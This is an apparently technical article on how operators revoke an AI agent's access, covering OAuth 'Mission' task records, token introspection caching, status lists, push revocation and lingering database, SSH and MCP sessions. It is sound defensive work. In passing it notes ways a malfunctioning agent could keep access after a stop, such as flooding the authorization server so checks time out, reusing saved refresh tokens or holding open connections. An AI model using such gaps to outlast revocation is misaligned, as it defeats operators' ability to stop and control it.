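| Grant Management for OAuth 2.0 | A user's consent to permissions | Withdraws that consent | OpenID Foundation specification |
| McGuinness's Mission | Task, permissions, approver, end date and state | Blocks every new token for the task | Individual draft, July 2026; names no implementation |
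| AAuth's mission | Task description, log and state | Blocks new tokens for the mission and should revoke existing ones | Individual draft, version 11, September 2026 |

Hardt lists four implementations of AAuth, in TypeScript, .NET, Python and Java, and rates all four exploratory. None of their descriptions mentions missions. The evidence for either design is therefore a specification and some worked examples, with no measurements of how a server performs under load or how long a revocation takes.

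*Mission-Bound AAuth* also describes an optional server that would hold one Mission record for both OAuth and AAuth, so a company with agents on each protocol wouldn't have to keep two sets of approvals.

### The invoice agent with a Mission

Suppose the finance manager had approved the invoice task as a Mission, and the company's own authorization server issued the tokens for both the accounting system and the customer-records provider. At 12:00 the manager revokes the Mission. If the agent's process restarts at 12:10 and loads the old refresh token from its saved state, the server refuses it. The server also refuses any copy of that token in a helper script, and the sub-agent can't renew its own token. The agent can no longer keep renewing its access until 17:00, and nobody had to track down individual credentials to prevent it.

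The wait is exactly as long as before: the accounting token still works until 12:03 and the customer-records token until 12:50.

Even without a list of tokens, the operator can now work out the latest time that wait could end. No token under the Mission was issued after 12:00, and none lasts longer than an hour, so all of them will have expired by 13:00. The server's issuance record would show that the last one expires at 12:50.

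Compared with the six steps for revoking credentials one by one, the work changes as follows:

| Step | After the Mission is revoked |
|---|---|
| 1. List the agent's credentials | Unnecessary for tokens issued under the Mission; still necessary for everything else |
| 2. Block new credentials | Done at the company's authorization server; cloud platforms and other servers remain |
| 3. Revoke refresh tokens | Unnecessary for the Mission, since the server refuses them |
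| 4. Revoke access tokens or wait | The wait remains |
| 5. Rotate static keys | Unchanged |
| 6. Disable accounts | Unnecessary for blocking the Mission's tokens; may still matter for other credentials |

With the Mission, the operator does not have to search for tokens that the company's server issued for this task, which are probably the largest class of credentials for an agent built entirely on OAuth. The operator still has to find any API key the agent has in a configuration file. Revoking the Mission also would not by itself block renewals of tokens that the customer-records provider issued from its own server.

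The manager's other applications and the second agent, which is halfway through the payroll, continue to work because they don't depend on this Mission. Revoking all of the manager's tokens would have interrupted both. How precisely the manager can stop work depends on how the company divides its tasks. McGuinness recommends a separate Mission for each concrete task. If the company had approved one broad Mission for "finance work", the manager could stop the invoices only by stopping everything else under it. But with separate Missions, someone who has lost trust in an agent with ten tasks has to revoke ten Missions. Each record includes the agent's client identifier, so an administrator could find them all with one search if the vendor's software supports it.

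The 12:20 payment still goes out, because the worker that submits it uses its own credential and never requests a token from the server under the Mission. If the company changed the worker to request such a token just before each payment, the server would reject the 12:20 request and the worker would have no valid credential for submitting the payment.

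## Who holds the task record and what should end it

Revoking a Mission blocks every new token for the task, but someone has to order the revocation. Until then, the authorization server keeps issuing tokens, even if the work no longer has a purpose. In the invoice example, the finance manager decides at noon that the agent must stop, but in many real tasks the person who learns that the work is over doesn't know about the agent.

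### Tasks that end before their tokens do

Suppose a manager approves an agent to deal with vendors during a three-week project, then leaves the company in the second week. The personnel department closes the manager's payroll and email accounts, but the agent keeps renewing its tokens and writing to vendors in the manager's name.

Suppose a security team gives an agent access to server logs to investigate a suspected breach. Another team resolves the breach at 16:00 and closes the ticket. The agent queued its analysis steps when the alarm came in, so it is still reading logs at 18:00.

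In a third case, a user approves an agent's task of drafting a financial report, finds that the figures are out of date, and withdraws approval in the company's approval system. That system isn't connected to the authorization server, so the agent keeps drafting.

Every token in these cases has a valid signature, a future expiry date and the right permissions. Monitoring software might not raise an alarm, because each agent is doing what somebody approved. In the case of the bad figures, the user decided to stop the agent, so the company only has to connect its approval system to the revocation command. But nobody made any decision about the vendor agent or the security agent, so something else has to trigger the stop.

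A task record may stay active even after the agent finishes the job. McGuinness's core draft has no "completed" state, although a task description can include success criteria. If the invoice agent pays its last invoice at 14:00, its Mission stays active until 17:00 unless someone revokes it. An optional companion draft adds a way to mark a Mission complete. In Hardt's protocol, the agent sends a summary of its work and proposes completion, and the mission ends only if the person accepts. Hardt expects most missions to end this way, but an agent that has crashed or gone wrong may never send the proposal.

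### Turning a business event into a stop

A company could connect the closing of an incident to the security agent's Mission like this:

1. When someone approves the task, the company stores the incident number with the Mission.
2. When the incident closes, the ticket system sends a message.
3. A small connecting program looks up the active Missions with that incident number.
4. The program revokes them, using a credential that can end Missions but can't create them.

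McGuinness allows extra fields in the record, but only at approval. If the company forgets to include the incident number at that point, it has to keep the link between the record and the incident in a separate list.

An employee's departure is easier to connect to a task, because the record already names the approver and the person whose access the agent uses, and the connecting program can search for either. Hardt gives a departure as an example of when the person server must revoke the link between an agent and its person. Revoking the link immediately prevents the agent from getting new authorization tokens, but somebody still has to tell the person server that the employee has left.

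This wiring involves several departments. The identity team usually runs the authorization server, but the personnel department knows who has left and the security team manages the tickets. Each department can send its own events, and the identity team can run the program that acts on them. Messages get lost, so the program should regularly compare the active Missions with the ticket system. If it does this every 15 minutes, a lost message adds at most about 15 minutes to the stop delay.

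No company will think of every event that could make a task pointless. An end date takes effect without any message or connection, so it also covers the events a company missed. The earlier the date, the less time a pointless task stays active. If the manager in the vendor case leaves at the start of the second week, a single three-week Mission stays active for two more weeks. If each week had its own Mission, the current one would end after one more week, and nobody could approve the next one in the manager's name. Weekly Missions would require two extra approvals over the project, and the agent could lose access halfway through a job if an approval came late.

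### Where to keep the record

#### At the authorization server

McGuinness's core draft keeps the record at the authorization server. The server already handles every renewal, so it can check the task's state and issue the token in one step, and the company doesn't have to run anything new.

However, a company with several authorization servers has several sets of records. Programs that never request tokens, such as the worker that submits the 12:20 payment, are also left out. The core draft lets a service ask about a Mission only by presenting a token issued under it. Looking up a Mission by its identifier is an optional companion feature.

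#### At a separate authority service

The record could instead be kept in a service that issues no tokens. Each authorization server would check the service before issuing a token, and schedulers, job queues and workflow tools could check it too. If the queued payment carried the Mission's identifier, the worker could look up the Mission's state just before 12:20 and drop the job if the Mission had ended. A single order ending the Mission would also cover every authorization server that checks the service, and the department responsible for approvals could run the service.

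The benefit for the payment comes from the lookup, and who operates the record matters little. A company with one authorization server could get the same result by adding the optional lookup there, so a separate service is mainly worthwhile for companies with several token servers or protocols.

One drawback is that checking the state and issuing the token become separate steps again, so a server can issue a token just after a revocation. If servers may reuse an answer for two minutes and tokens last five, an agent could keep access for seven minutes after the revocation. An operator calculating when the last token will expire has to add those two minutes.

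#### No lasting record

A company can also avoid giving the agent lasting authority. A person approves each consequential action, and the agent receives a credential for that action alone. To stop the agent, the person declines the next request, and no one has to find a refresh token or remember to end a task record.

If an invoice agent makes 200 payments a day and each needs a 30-second approval, the approver spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. The agent also can't work overnight unless an approver is on duty. When requests are frequent, people stop reading them closely. Hardt describes a related danger, in which an agent gains broad authority through a series of small requests that are each easy to approve. Hardt therefore recommends showing the approver everything already accepted along with each new request.

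If the company automates the approvals to save time, the rule that grants them becomes a lasting authority that someone has to be able to switch off. Approving each step doesn't deal with delayed work either, because a payment approved at 11:00 for 12:20 still goes out unless the worker checks again.

Having a person confirm each action suits large or irreversible actions, regulated work, and companies that don't yet know how their agents behave. It also works well with a task record. For example, a finance manager could approve an invoice task once and still confirm each payment above, say, $10,000.

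### When the record's holder is unreachable

If the authorization server holds the record and goes down, it can't issue any tokens, so agents lose access as their tokens expire. If a separate authority service holds it, the token servers may still be running when the record is unavailable, so the company has to decide in advance whether they should refuse all requests under task records (failing closed) or continue as if every task were still active (failing open).

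Suppose the authority service is down from 11:55 to 12:25. The manager's order at 12:00 fails, and the manager resends it as soon as the service returns. The invoice agent renews its five-minute accounting token at 11:53, 11:58 and so on, and its customer-records token runs until 12:50. The payroll agent, which should keep working, also uses five-minute tokens.

| | Token servers fail closed | Token servers fail open |
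|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent at the accounting system | Loses access at 11:58 | Loses access at 12:28 |
| Invoice agent at the customer-records provider | Loses access at 12:50 | Loses access at 12:50 |
| Payroll agent | Loses access by 12:00, can renew from 12:25 | Keeps working |

Failing closed stops the invoice agent's accounting work half an hour sooner but interrupts the payroll. It also doesn't end the Mission. If nobody sends the order again, the record still reads "active" at 12:25 and the invoice agent resumes work. An operator who can't reach the record needs to keep resending the order, even if the agent appears to have stopped.

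A wrongly stopped task is also easier to notice than one that wrongly continues. If payroll stops, someone complains within the hour, but a revoked or pointless task that keeps running appears in the logs as ordinary requests with valid tokens. A sensible default is therefore to fail closed for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and to let agents keep reading low-risk data for a short, fixed time based on the last known state.

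### Objections to the task record

The most practical objection to a task record is that it puts too much load on one server. Every token request now needs a state check, and the same server may also handle every employee's login. A slow server delays renewals, which shortens an agent's access, so the load is less of a problem for stopping agents than it seems. The danger is that it could also delay revocation. An agent stuck in a loop could flood the server with token requests, and the order to stop it would wait in the same queue. The revocation command should therefore have its own capacity.

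It is a more serious problem if an intruder takes control of the server that holds the record. The intruder could change a revoked task back to active while the operator still believed the agent had stopped. Both drafts forbid that change, but the server's own software enforces the rule, and the hashes in McGuinness's record don't help because neither covers the task's state. Hardt acknowledges that compromise of a person server could affect every agent and mission it manages, and calls for access controls, audit logs and monitoring.

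An intruder who controls an ordinary authorization server can already issue tokens at will, so the task record mainly adds a new way to hide rather than a new way to get in. A separate authority service divides the risk, because an intruder would have to take over that service to change the record or revive a task, and a token server to sign tokens. But a service that governs many token servers is a more valuable target. In either design, the company needs a way to cut off the agent at the accounting system itself, in case it can't trust the record.

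#### Vague tasks and changing plans

A person's request is also hard to turn into exact limits. "Schedule a meeting with the engineering team" might require one calendar entry and a few invitations, or it might mean reading everyone's calendar, booking a room and logging the meeting in a customer database. The person who approves the derived permissions may not notice which interpretation the server used.

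To solve this, Hardt leaves fixed rules to the services and gives questions of judgment, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, to the person or a supervisor acting for them. The supervisor may also be an AI agent. Hardt chooses this over a more precise policy language, arguing that earlier attempts to make permissions machine-readable across organizations have not scaled. Rich Authorization Requests, for example, need the client and server to agree on the format for each kind of permission.

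This objection is much more about authorization than about stopping. The server can end a task using only its identifier and state, even if the permissions are badly designed. But loose permissions increase the damage an agent can cause before its last token expires.

A change of plan can make an agent harder to stop. An agent may discover a useful tool halfway through a task and need permission it doesn't have. In McGuinness's design, approving the addition creates a successor Mission. An operator who has only the original Mission's identifier might find that Mission closed while the agent works under the successor. McGuinness allows companion drafts to add a field linking the two, and a stop command should follow that link. The extra approvals also give people a reason to approve very broad tasks at the start, and ending a broad task interrupts more work.

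#### What the model does between requests

Tokens govern requests to services but not what a model does with the responses, so an agent can misuse permissions it legitimately holds. The task record doesn't show that the agent has gone wrong, so the company needs another way to find out, such as monitoring. Once someone knows, revoking the Mission works as usual, but the model can still process data it has already received, which is a reason to kill the process as well.

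#### Proposals that reuse existing standards

Other proposals for agent access add fewer new parts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, proposes best practices based on existing standards and defines no new protocol. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also uses existing mechanisms where possible and adds no new token fields or server addresses.

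McGuinness presents the Mission as a layer that Kasselman and colleagues deliberately left out, and neither proposal is an argument against task records. Kasselman and colleagues' approach is probably easier to adopt, but a company that follows it without keeping its own task record would still have to find and revoke an agent's credentials one by one.

### False stops and who may order one

Stopping the wrong agent, or stopping the right one too early, also creates work. If a payroll agent stops after 40 of 100 payments, whoever restarts the work has to find out which 40 people were paid. The restart also needs a new approval, because a revoked task can't become active again.

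Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports the advice of Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the business-software company ServiceNow. Pitre would pause and investigate an agent that has stopped producing results, but would "pull the plug" on one that is limited to 10% discounts and starts giving 100% after an attack. Pitre also wants operators to know which business processes depend on an agent before they act. ServiceNow sells software that maps these dependencies, but a company could instead record them when it approves the agent's task, so nobody has to work them out during an emergency.

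Pausing needs a reversible state, which McGuinness leaves to a companion draft. Hardt rejects pausing because the person server cannot notify an agent that its mission has resumed, so the agent might have to keep checking for hours.

The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force discussed a similar "suspended" status for tokens. According to its minutes (IETF, 2025), one participant said many enterprise systems avoid this status because it is too complex, while another said it could be useful when a phone is lost.

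The difficulty Hardt describes is restarting an agent, which an operator could do by hand. A pause can block new tokens as quickly as a revocation. It is also easy to reverse if ordered by mistake, so a manager who doubts an agent may act without waiting for proof.

More parties should be able to stop a task than to approve one, since a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong approval. Both drafts let parties other than the approver stop a task, and Hardt's lets an agent withdraw its own mission. McGuinness's record has room for only one approver, so if a company requires two signatures, the second signer has no guaranteed way to end the task unless the company provides one.

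If an event stops an agent automatically, anyone who can cause that event can stop the agent. An intruder who can close incident tickets could shut down the agent that is investigating the intrusion. For agents that protect something, closing the ticket should instead send a named person a request to confirm the stop. If nobody answers, the agent should stop on the Mission's end date.

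## How quickly services learn that a token is no longer good

Revoking the Mission at noon stops the invoice agent from getting new tokens, but the customer-records provider can keep accepting the old one until 12:50. To reject it sooner, the provider needs newer information than the token contains. It could check with the authorization server on each request, check less often and reuse the result, download a list of token statuses, or receive a message when a status changes. If a service does none of these, the stop delay can be as long as the token's remaining lifetime, L, plus any leeway for clock differences.

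### Asking about every request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized how a resource server asks an authorization server whether a token is still valid. The resource server sends the token and its own credentials to a special address at the authorization server. The authorization server checks the token's signature and dates, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether the resource server may accept it. The reply is a small JSON object with one required field, `active`, which is true or false.

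If the answer is false, the authorization server should give no reason, to avoid disclosing its internal state. The reply is the same for a revoked token, a token that never existed and a token the service isn't allowed to check. A service that suddenly gets "false" for every token may therefore have lost its permission to check them.

If a service asks the authorization server about every request, the delay is p + r, where p is the time a revocation takes to reach every copy of the server's records and r is the time the service waits for an answer. Normally r is a fraction of a second, but p can be much longer. *Revoke token sometimes takes 2mins*, an old forum post, describes a delay in Apigee, a product that controls access to web services. A user revoked a token and then looked up its status every five seconds, and it remained "approved" for about 150 seconds. Asking more often wouldn't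 have helped, because the record was out of date. Smith, another Apigee user, saw delays of up to about 7 seconds, which someone on the forum attributed to database replication. These are informal reports about one product, but they show why a company should measure p on its own system.

### One answer for the token and the task

Ordinary introspection covers only the token. Under McGuinness's draft, the authorization server answers "true" only if the token is valid and its Mission is still active. While the invoice Mission is active, the reply about the accounting token would look like this, with several fields left out:

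```json
{
  "active": true,
  "mission": {
    "id": "msn_Jt5wQ0cXe7RbUa2LkM9z",
    "issuer": "https://login.company.example",
    "authority_hash": "sha-256:9fK2...",
    "state": "active"
  }
}
```

After the manager revokes the Mission, the same token produces this:

```json
{
  "active": false,
  "mission": {
    "id": "msn_Jt5wQ0cXe7RbUa2LkM9z",
    "issuer": "https://login.company.example",
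    "authority_hash": "sha-256:9fK2...",
    "state": "revoked"
  }
}
```

A service that already uses introspection and reads only the `active` field needs no new code to reject the agent. The `state` field lets services and operators distinguish an ended task from a bad token. Telling a caller why a token is inactive departs from Richer's advice, so McGuinness restricts this to authenticated callers that are authorized for the token, such as the service it was issued for.

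A service can use a token to find out what happened to the task only while the token itself is still valid. Once the accounting token expires at 12:03, the reply is "false" with no `mission` field.

Only the server that issued the Mission may report its state. If the customer-records provider accepts tokens from the company's server and has an account there, it can query that server for the state. If the provider issues its own tokens, its authorization server can return the Mission's identifier but not its state.

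### Reusing the answer

Richer lets a service cache an answer, meaning store and reuse it for a while. If the answer includes the token's expiry time, the service must not keep it past then. Otherwise the standard sets no maximum and leaves the choice to system designers, who must weigh network traffic against the risk of accepting a revoked token. Services that handle very sensitive data can turn caching off.

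Let c be the cache time. The longest delay arises as follows:

1. Someone revokes the task, but for a period p, an outdated copy of the record can still produce the answer "active".
2. The service asks at the end of that period and receives the answer r later.
3. The service reuses the answer for a further period c.

The longest stop delay is therefore p + r + c, or L if that is shorter. For a busy agent, the average is closer to p + r + c/2, because the order to stop usually arrives partway through the cached answer's lifetime.

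Each service checks each token with the authorization server at most once every c seconds, so N live tokens in use at S services produce at most N × S / c queries per second. For example, if 1,000 agents each have one token that three services accept, and p and r add up to two seconds, a 60-second cache limits the load to 1,000 × 3 / 60 = 50 queries per second and the delay to 62 seconds. Halving the cache time doubles the maximum load to 100 queries per second and reduces the longest delay to 32 seconds.

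| Cache time | Longest delay | Most queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | One for every request the agents make |
| 15 seconds | 17 seconds | 200 |
| 30 seconds | 32 seconds | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 62 seconds | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 2 seconds | 10 |

If each agent had a separate token for each service, as McGuinness recommends, N would be 3,000 and S would be 1, with the same result.

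Caching introspection answers for 60 seconds creates about as much load as giving every agent one-minute tokens, and the delay before a service learns that a token is no longer good is about the same. Unlike very short tokens, introspection works on long-lived tokens that agents already hold and lets a service vary the cache time by action. The accounting system could reuse an answer for a minute when the agent reads an invoice but check again before the agent posts an adjustment.

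These figures depend on how the service builds its cache. If the accounting system runs on ten machines that don't share a cache, each sends its own queries, and the maximum load is ten times higher. A more dangerous mistake is a cache that restarts its timer whenever a program reads an entry. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds would then keep the "active" answer in the cache until the token expired. The timer should start when the answer arrives, and reads should not restart it.

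An agent's speed matters as much as the cache time. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) summarizes an essay by Michał Piszczek, who estimates exposure as the delay times the rate of accepted actions times the average irreversible harm per action. At 100 actions per second, an agent can take 6,000 actions during a 60-second cache, while a person clicking through a website might take five. For privileged changes, Piszczek's example of a proper target is for 99% of revocations to take full effect within five seconds across all of the company's regions. A service with a 60-second cache can't meet that target for a constantly active agent.

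### Downloading a list

A service can download the status of many tokens at once instead of asking about each one. *Token Status List* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2024) defines a format for this. Each token contains the address of a list and a position on it. The service downloads the list, which the publisher protects against tampering, and looks up the entry at that position. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. The IETF's steering group approved the specification as a standard in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* history page.

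The longest delay is the publication delay plus the refresh interval and the download time. If the authorization server publishes a new list every minute and services download it every five minutes, a revocation can take about six minutes to reach them. That doesn't help with a five-minute token, but it would cut the wait for the customer-records token from 50 minutes to about six.

The number of downloads doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Three services that each refresh every five minutes together average one download every 100 seconds, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. The list does get longer with more tokens.

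The list is harder to use for stopping a task because it covers individual tokens rather than tasks. McGuinness notes that revoking a Mission doesn't by itself revoke the tokens under it as individual credentials. A server that combines the two designs would therefore have to look up every live token issued under the Mission and mark each one invalid on the list. Otherwise, services will still find the tokens marked valid after the manager has ended the task.

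A service also needs a rule for tokens it can't find in the list. The draft under review in January 2026 recommended rejecting a token whose position is beyond the end of the list. Reviewer Orie Steele asked why this wasn't mandatory, since nobody can tell such a token's status.

The documentation for Legant, a system for issuing and checking tokens, describes a smaller list of only the revoked tokens that haven't expired. This keeps the download short, but services treat any unlisted token as good, so a service with an outdated copy accepts tokens revoked since its last download.

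### Receiving a message

In a push system, the authorization server sends each service a message only when something changes. The delay is the time needed to create, deliver and process the message. If a message is lost, the service may keep accepting the token until it expires.

ArdurAI's *Revocation v0.1*, another project's specification, addresses part of this problem by having the service respond to a message by discarding its cached status and downloading the current list. A mistaken message therefore can't change a token's status. The service also downloads the list regularly, so a lost message delays the update by at most one refresh interval.

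#### Microsoft's version

The most extensively documented example is a Microsoft feature for Entra, its sign-in service. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains that the company first tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. Instead, Entra now notifies participating services of five kinds of event:

- an administrator deletes or disables a user's account;
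- someone changes or resets the user's password;
- multifactor authentication is turned on for the user;
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens;
- Entra detects a high risk that someone has compromised the account.

When the application next presents its token, the service rejects it with a special error, and the application has to ask Entra for a new token instead of reusing the stored one.

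Microsoft aims for services to respond in near real time but warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to reach them. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day to take effect. Rules about network location apply immediately because the service checks the address of each request. If an administrator disables an account and then re-enables it, Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to accept the user again.

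Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports independent measurements by the security company ERNW. Testers triggered each documented event three times for each of four services and then sent a request every ten seconds until the service rejected the token.

| Service | Typical time until rejection |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes, even after an explicit revocation |
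| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes for the same event |

High-risk detections often took two to five minutes even at the faster services. Three runs per case are too few for a guarantee, but they suggest the 15-minute warning is a cautious upper limit.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Microsoft says the feature focuses on Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams. Microsoft Graph, a shared interface to the company's services, also enforces some policies directly. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, adds the database service Dataverse and several Dynamics 365 products. The testers obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found that only 33 supported the feature. Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Azure Storage did not. Other companies can't connect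 their own services, and Entra doesn't offer introspection as an alternative.

An application also has to request the right kind of token. Insinuator found that even Microsoft's own applications regularly requested ordinary tokens from services that support the feature. An operator who expects to stop an agent this way should check Entra's sign-in logs, which record whether the token was covered for each sign-in.

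Tokens covered by continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual hour or so. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) replies that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". The underlying disagreement is about how often an event fails to arrive or doesn't cover the reason for stopping the agent.

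A rough calculation suggests that if messages fail to cover just over 3% of stops, the average wait is longer with 28-hour tokens than with ordinary one-hour tokens and no messages. This assumes that a message normally takes five minutes to work and that the order to stop comes at a random moment in the token's life, so a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average and a 28-hour token has 14 hours. In the tests, only seven of the 33 services issued the longer tokens, and an administrator can shorten those to 60 to 90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency rule.

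The end of a task is not one of the five events, so to stop the invoice agent through this feature, an administrator would have to revoke all of the finance manager's refresh tokens. This would have the same side effects as Parecki's global revocation.

### When the check gets no answer

The introspection standard doesn't specify what a service that depends on a live check should do when the check times out. McGuinness's rule for unrecognized Mission states doesn't cover this case, because a timeout returns no state. Legant treats a database error as "not active" and rejects the request.

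If the service can't reach the authorization server to check a token, it should refuse payments and other consequential actions, just as it should when it can't reach the task record. It can set a short time limit on the check, perhaps a second, and retry once before refusing. The refusal should use code 503 rather than 401, the code for a bad token, because a 401 would prompt many applications to request new tokens from an authorization server that is already having trouble responding.

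For low-risk reading, a service could reuse its last answer for a fixed grace period, g, as long as the token hasn't expired. The longest delay is then p + r + c + g. With a 60-second cache and a five-minute grace period, an agent could keep reading for just over six minutes after a revocation.

Accepting any token with a valid signature during an outage is much riskier. A malfunctioning agent could flood the authorization server with requests, make the checks time out, and so keep its access until its token expires.

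### Recognizing an outdated answer in the logs

An operator who sees an accepted request after the stop needs to know whether the service was reusing an old answer or the agent had another way in. Comparing the authorization server's log with the service's log usually settles it. With a 60-second cache, the combined record for the accounting system might read:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 11:59:50 | Accounting system asks about the token and gets "active" |
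| 12:00:00 | Manager revokes the Mission |
| 12:00:31 | Accounting system accepts an adjustment without asking |
| 12:00:52 | Accounting system asks again, gets "inactive" and rejects the request |

The adjustment at 12:00:31 came within 60 seconds of the last answer, and the authorization server has no record of a query then, so the service must have relied on the cached answer. The stop delay was 31 seconds.

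If the service runs on several machines with separate caches, the log may alternate between accepting and rejecting the same token for up to a minute. An operator could mistake this for an agent switching credentials. The operator can tell that it is the same token from its identifier, which McGuinness recommends logging together with the Mission's. Services should also log the age of the cached answer behind each decision so the operator doesn't have to reconstruct it.

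A request accepted more than p + r + c after the revocation needs another explanation. The service may have restarted its cache timer or accepted the token during a timeout, or the two servers' clocks may be out of sync.

It is better to find such faults before an emergency. Lane describes Piszczek's test, in which a tester uses a credential at every service and in every region, revokes it, and keeps sending requests until every service rejects them. The tester then repeats the test with a lost message, a wrong clock or the revocation database offline. Only the slowest result matters, because the agent needs just one service that still accepts the credential.

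### The invoice agent with a 60-second cache

Suppose both services now use introspection with a 60-second cache, and propagation and request time again add up to two seconds. If the manager revokes the Mission at 12:00:00, both services reject the agent by 12:01:02. That deadline is about two minutes earlier than before at the accounting system and about 49 minutes earlier at the customer-records provider, so an operator with time to convert only one service should choose the provider.

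The table gives the latest time at which each service could still accept the agent's token, ignoring clock leeway. It assumes the list timings from the earlier example and a message that takes 40 seconds.

| How the service finds out | Accounting system | Customer-records provider |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for expiry | 12:03:00 | 12:50:00 |
| Downloads a status list | 12:03:00 | about 12:06 |
| Asks, with a 60-second cache | 12:01:02 | 12:01:02 |
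| Receives a message | 12:00:40, or 12:03:00 if it gets lost | 12:00:40, or 12:50:00 if it gets lost |
| Asks about every request | 12:00:02 | 12:00:02 |

The provider has to cooperate in every case except the first. Introspection requires it to call another company's server while handling its customers' requests, and it may refuse to make its service depend on that server.

None of these checks would stop the 12:20 payment, which uses the worker's credential. The database may not recheck the credential for the connection from 10:30, since many databases check a credential only when a connection opens.

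## Open connections and cached permissions

Many services, including databases, check a credential only when a connection opens. This saves time, because setting up a secure connection can take longer than running a command. But a connected agent never has to present the credential again, so the service may accept its commands for hours after the credential is revoked.

### Database sessions

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, checks credentials only at connection time (Awekar, 2026). A session keeps running after an administrator deletes its role (PostgreSQL's term for an account) and after the OAuth token or certificate used to log in expires. Awekar's *Continuous re-validation of session credentials* proposes changing this.

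Removing a PostgreSQL role's right to log in doesn't end its open sessions. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the LOGIN attribute controls only whether a client can connect using the role. To end an open session, an administrator calls `pg_terminate_backend` with the session's process ID. PostgreSQL's *System Administration Functions* also describes `pg_cancel_backend`, which cancels the current query but leaves the session open. To use either function, anyone who isn't a superuser needs membership in the session's role or a special permission, and only a superuser can end a superuser's session.

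PostgreSQL checks table permissions each time it runs a statement. An operator who can't end a session could therefore revoke the role's permission to change the payments table, which would block the next attempt even on an open connection.

Short-lived credentials have the same limitation. On AWS, an agent can log in to a database with a 15-minute token instead of a password, but AWS's *IAM database authentication for MariaDB, MySQL, and PostgreSQL* states that the token doesn't affect a session that is already open. If the invoice agent created its token at 10:29, the token expired at 10:44 and could no longer be used to open a new connection, but the existing connection was still working at noon.

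### WebSockets and other streams

A WebSocket is a two-way connection that begins as an ordinary web request. The agent can send a token with that first request, but later messages have no standard place for one. The server checks the token again only if its developers wrote code to do so. The server can close the connection at any time, but it must keep its own record of which connections belong to which agent to know which ones to close.

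One solution is to require the agent to send a new token over the open connection before the old one expires, and to close the connection if no valid token arrives. The delay is then at most the old token's remaining lifetime.

Streamed responses, in which a service answers one request in parts over time, raise the same problem. If the invoice agent subscribed at 11:55 to changes in customer records, the provider might keep sending updates after the agent's token expired at 12:50.

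TLS, the encryption protocol that protects most web traffic, uses certificates to establish identity. Dukhovni (2017) explains in *Existing connections on certification expires* that an authenticated TLS connection continues until one side disconnects, even if the certificate has expired.

### SSH sessions

SSH gives a program encrypted access to another computer's command line. Companies often issue short-lived SSH certificates so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. The server checks the certificate's dates and its own list of revoked keys at login, and the session can continue after the certificate expires. A client can also keep one connection open and start new sessions over it without logging in again, so an agent may be able to begin new work after its certificate expires.

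On most Linux systems, an administrator can end a session with `loginctl terminate-session` and the session ID. OpenSSH's `ClientAliveInterval` and `ClientAliveCountMax` settings detect clients that have stopped responding, so they don't disconnect a working agent, which still responds. Some administrators used to set `ClientAliveCountMax` to zero to end inactive sessions. Red Hat reports in *SSH server no longer terminate inactive sessions when setting ClientAliveCountMax=0* that this no longer works as of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.6.

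Teleport, a gateway for remote access, has an idle timeout and a setting called `disconnect_expired_cert`, which ends a session when its certificate expires. The certificate setting is the useful one for stopping an agent, because a busy agent never becomes idle.

### Tool sessions under MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. For tools reached over the web, the November 2025 version of the specification requires the client to send its access token with every request, even within one session. Revoking the token can therefore stop a session at the next request, if the server checks for revocation. A tool call already running may still finish.

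The server can end an MCP session at any time, and it then answers any request for that session with HTTP 404. The specification requires the client to respond by starting a new session, so an operator who ends the session without revoking the token only makes the agent reconnect.

Tools that run on the agent's own machine are local programs started by the agent's software, and they typically read an API key from their environment at startup. Deleting the key from the configuration file doesn't change the copy that a running program already has. The operator has to kill the program and revoke the key at the service that accepts it, in case other copies exist.

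### Caches between the agent and the service

Many agents reach services through a tool broker, often an MCP server, that calls the services on the agent's behalf. Under the MCP specification, the server must not pass on the agent's token, so it needs a separate credential for a service such as an accounting system. Revoking the agent's token blocks new requests to the broker, but the broker can still use its own credential for work it has already accepted. To stop that work, the operator has to cancel it at the broker or revoke the broker's credential, though revoking the credential may interrupt other agents.

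A gateway or broker may also store permission decisions, such as "this agent may post adjustments", separately from any introspection answers that the service caches. The combined delay depends on where each program gets its answer. Suppose a gateway caches decisions for one minute and a broker for five:

- If each asks the authorization server independently and a request must pass both, the gateway refuses the agent after about a minute.
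- If the broker copies its answers from the gateway's cache, the broker could receive an answer that is already a minute old and reuse it for five more, for a total of six minutes.

In the first case, a request that reaches the broker without passing through the gateway could still succeed for five minutes.

Changing a gateway's settings may not affect its open connections. According to Citrix, existing encrypted connections in one of its products keep their old settings until they close. To close them immediately, an administrator has to disable and re-enable each affected component, which also disconnects everyone else using it.

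The agent's harness may also keep credentials and tool connection details in its saved state. The operator should clear these before anyone restarts the harness. A better harness would check the task record before restoring any connection. Some harnesses may also store a list of available tools, but removing a tool from that list doesn't block access to it, so the server has to refuse the call.

### Closing connections in the right order

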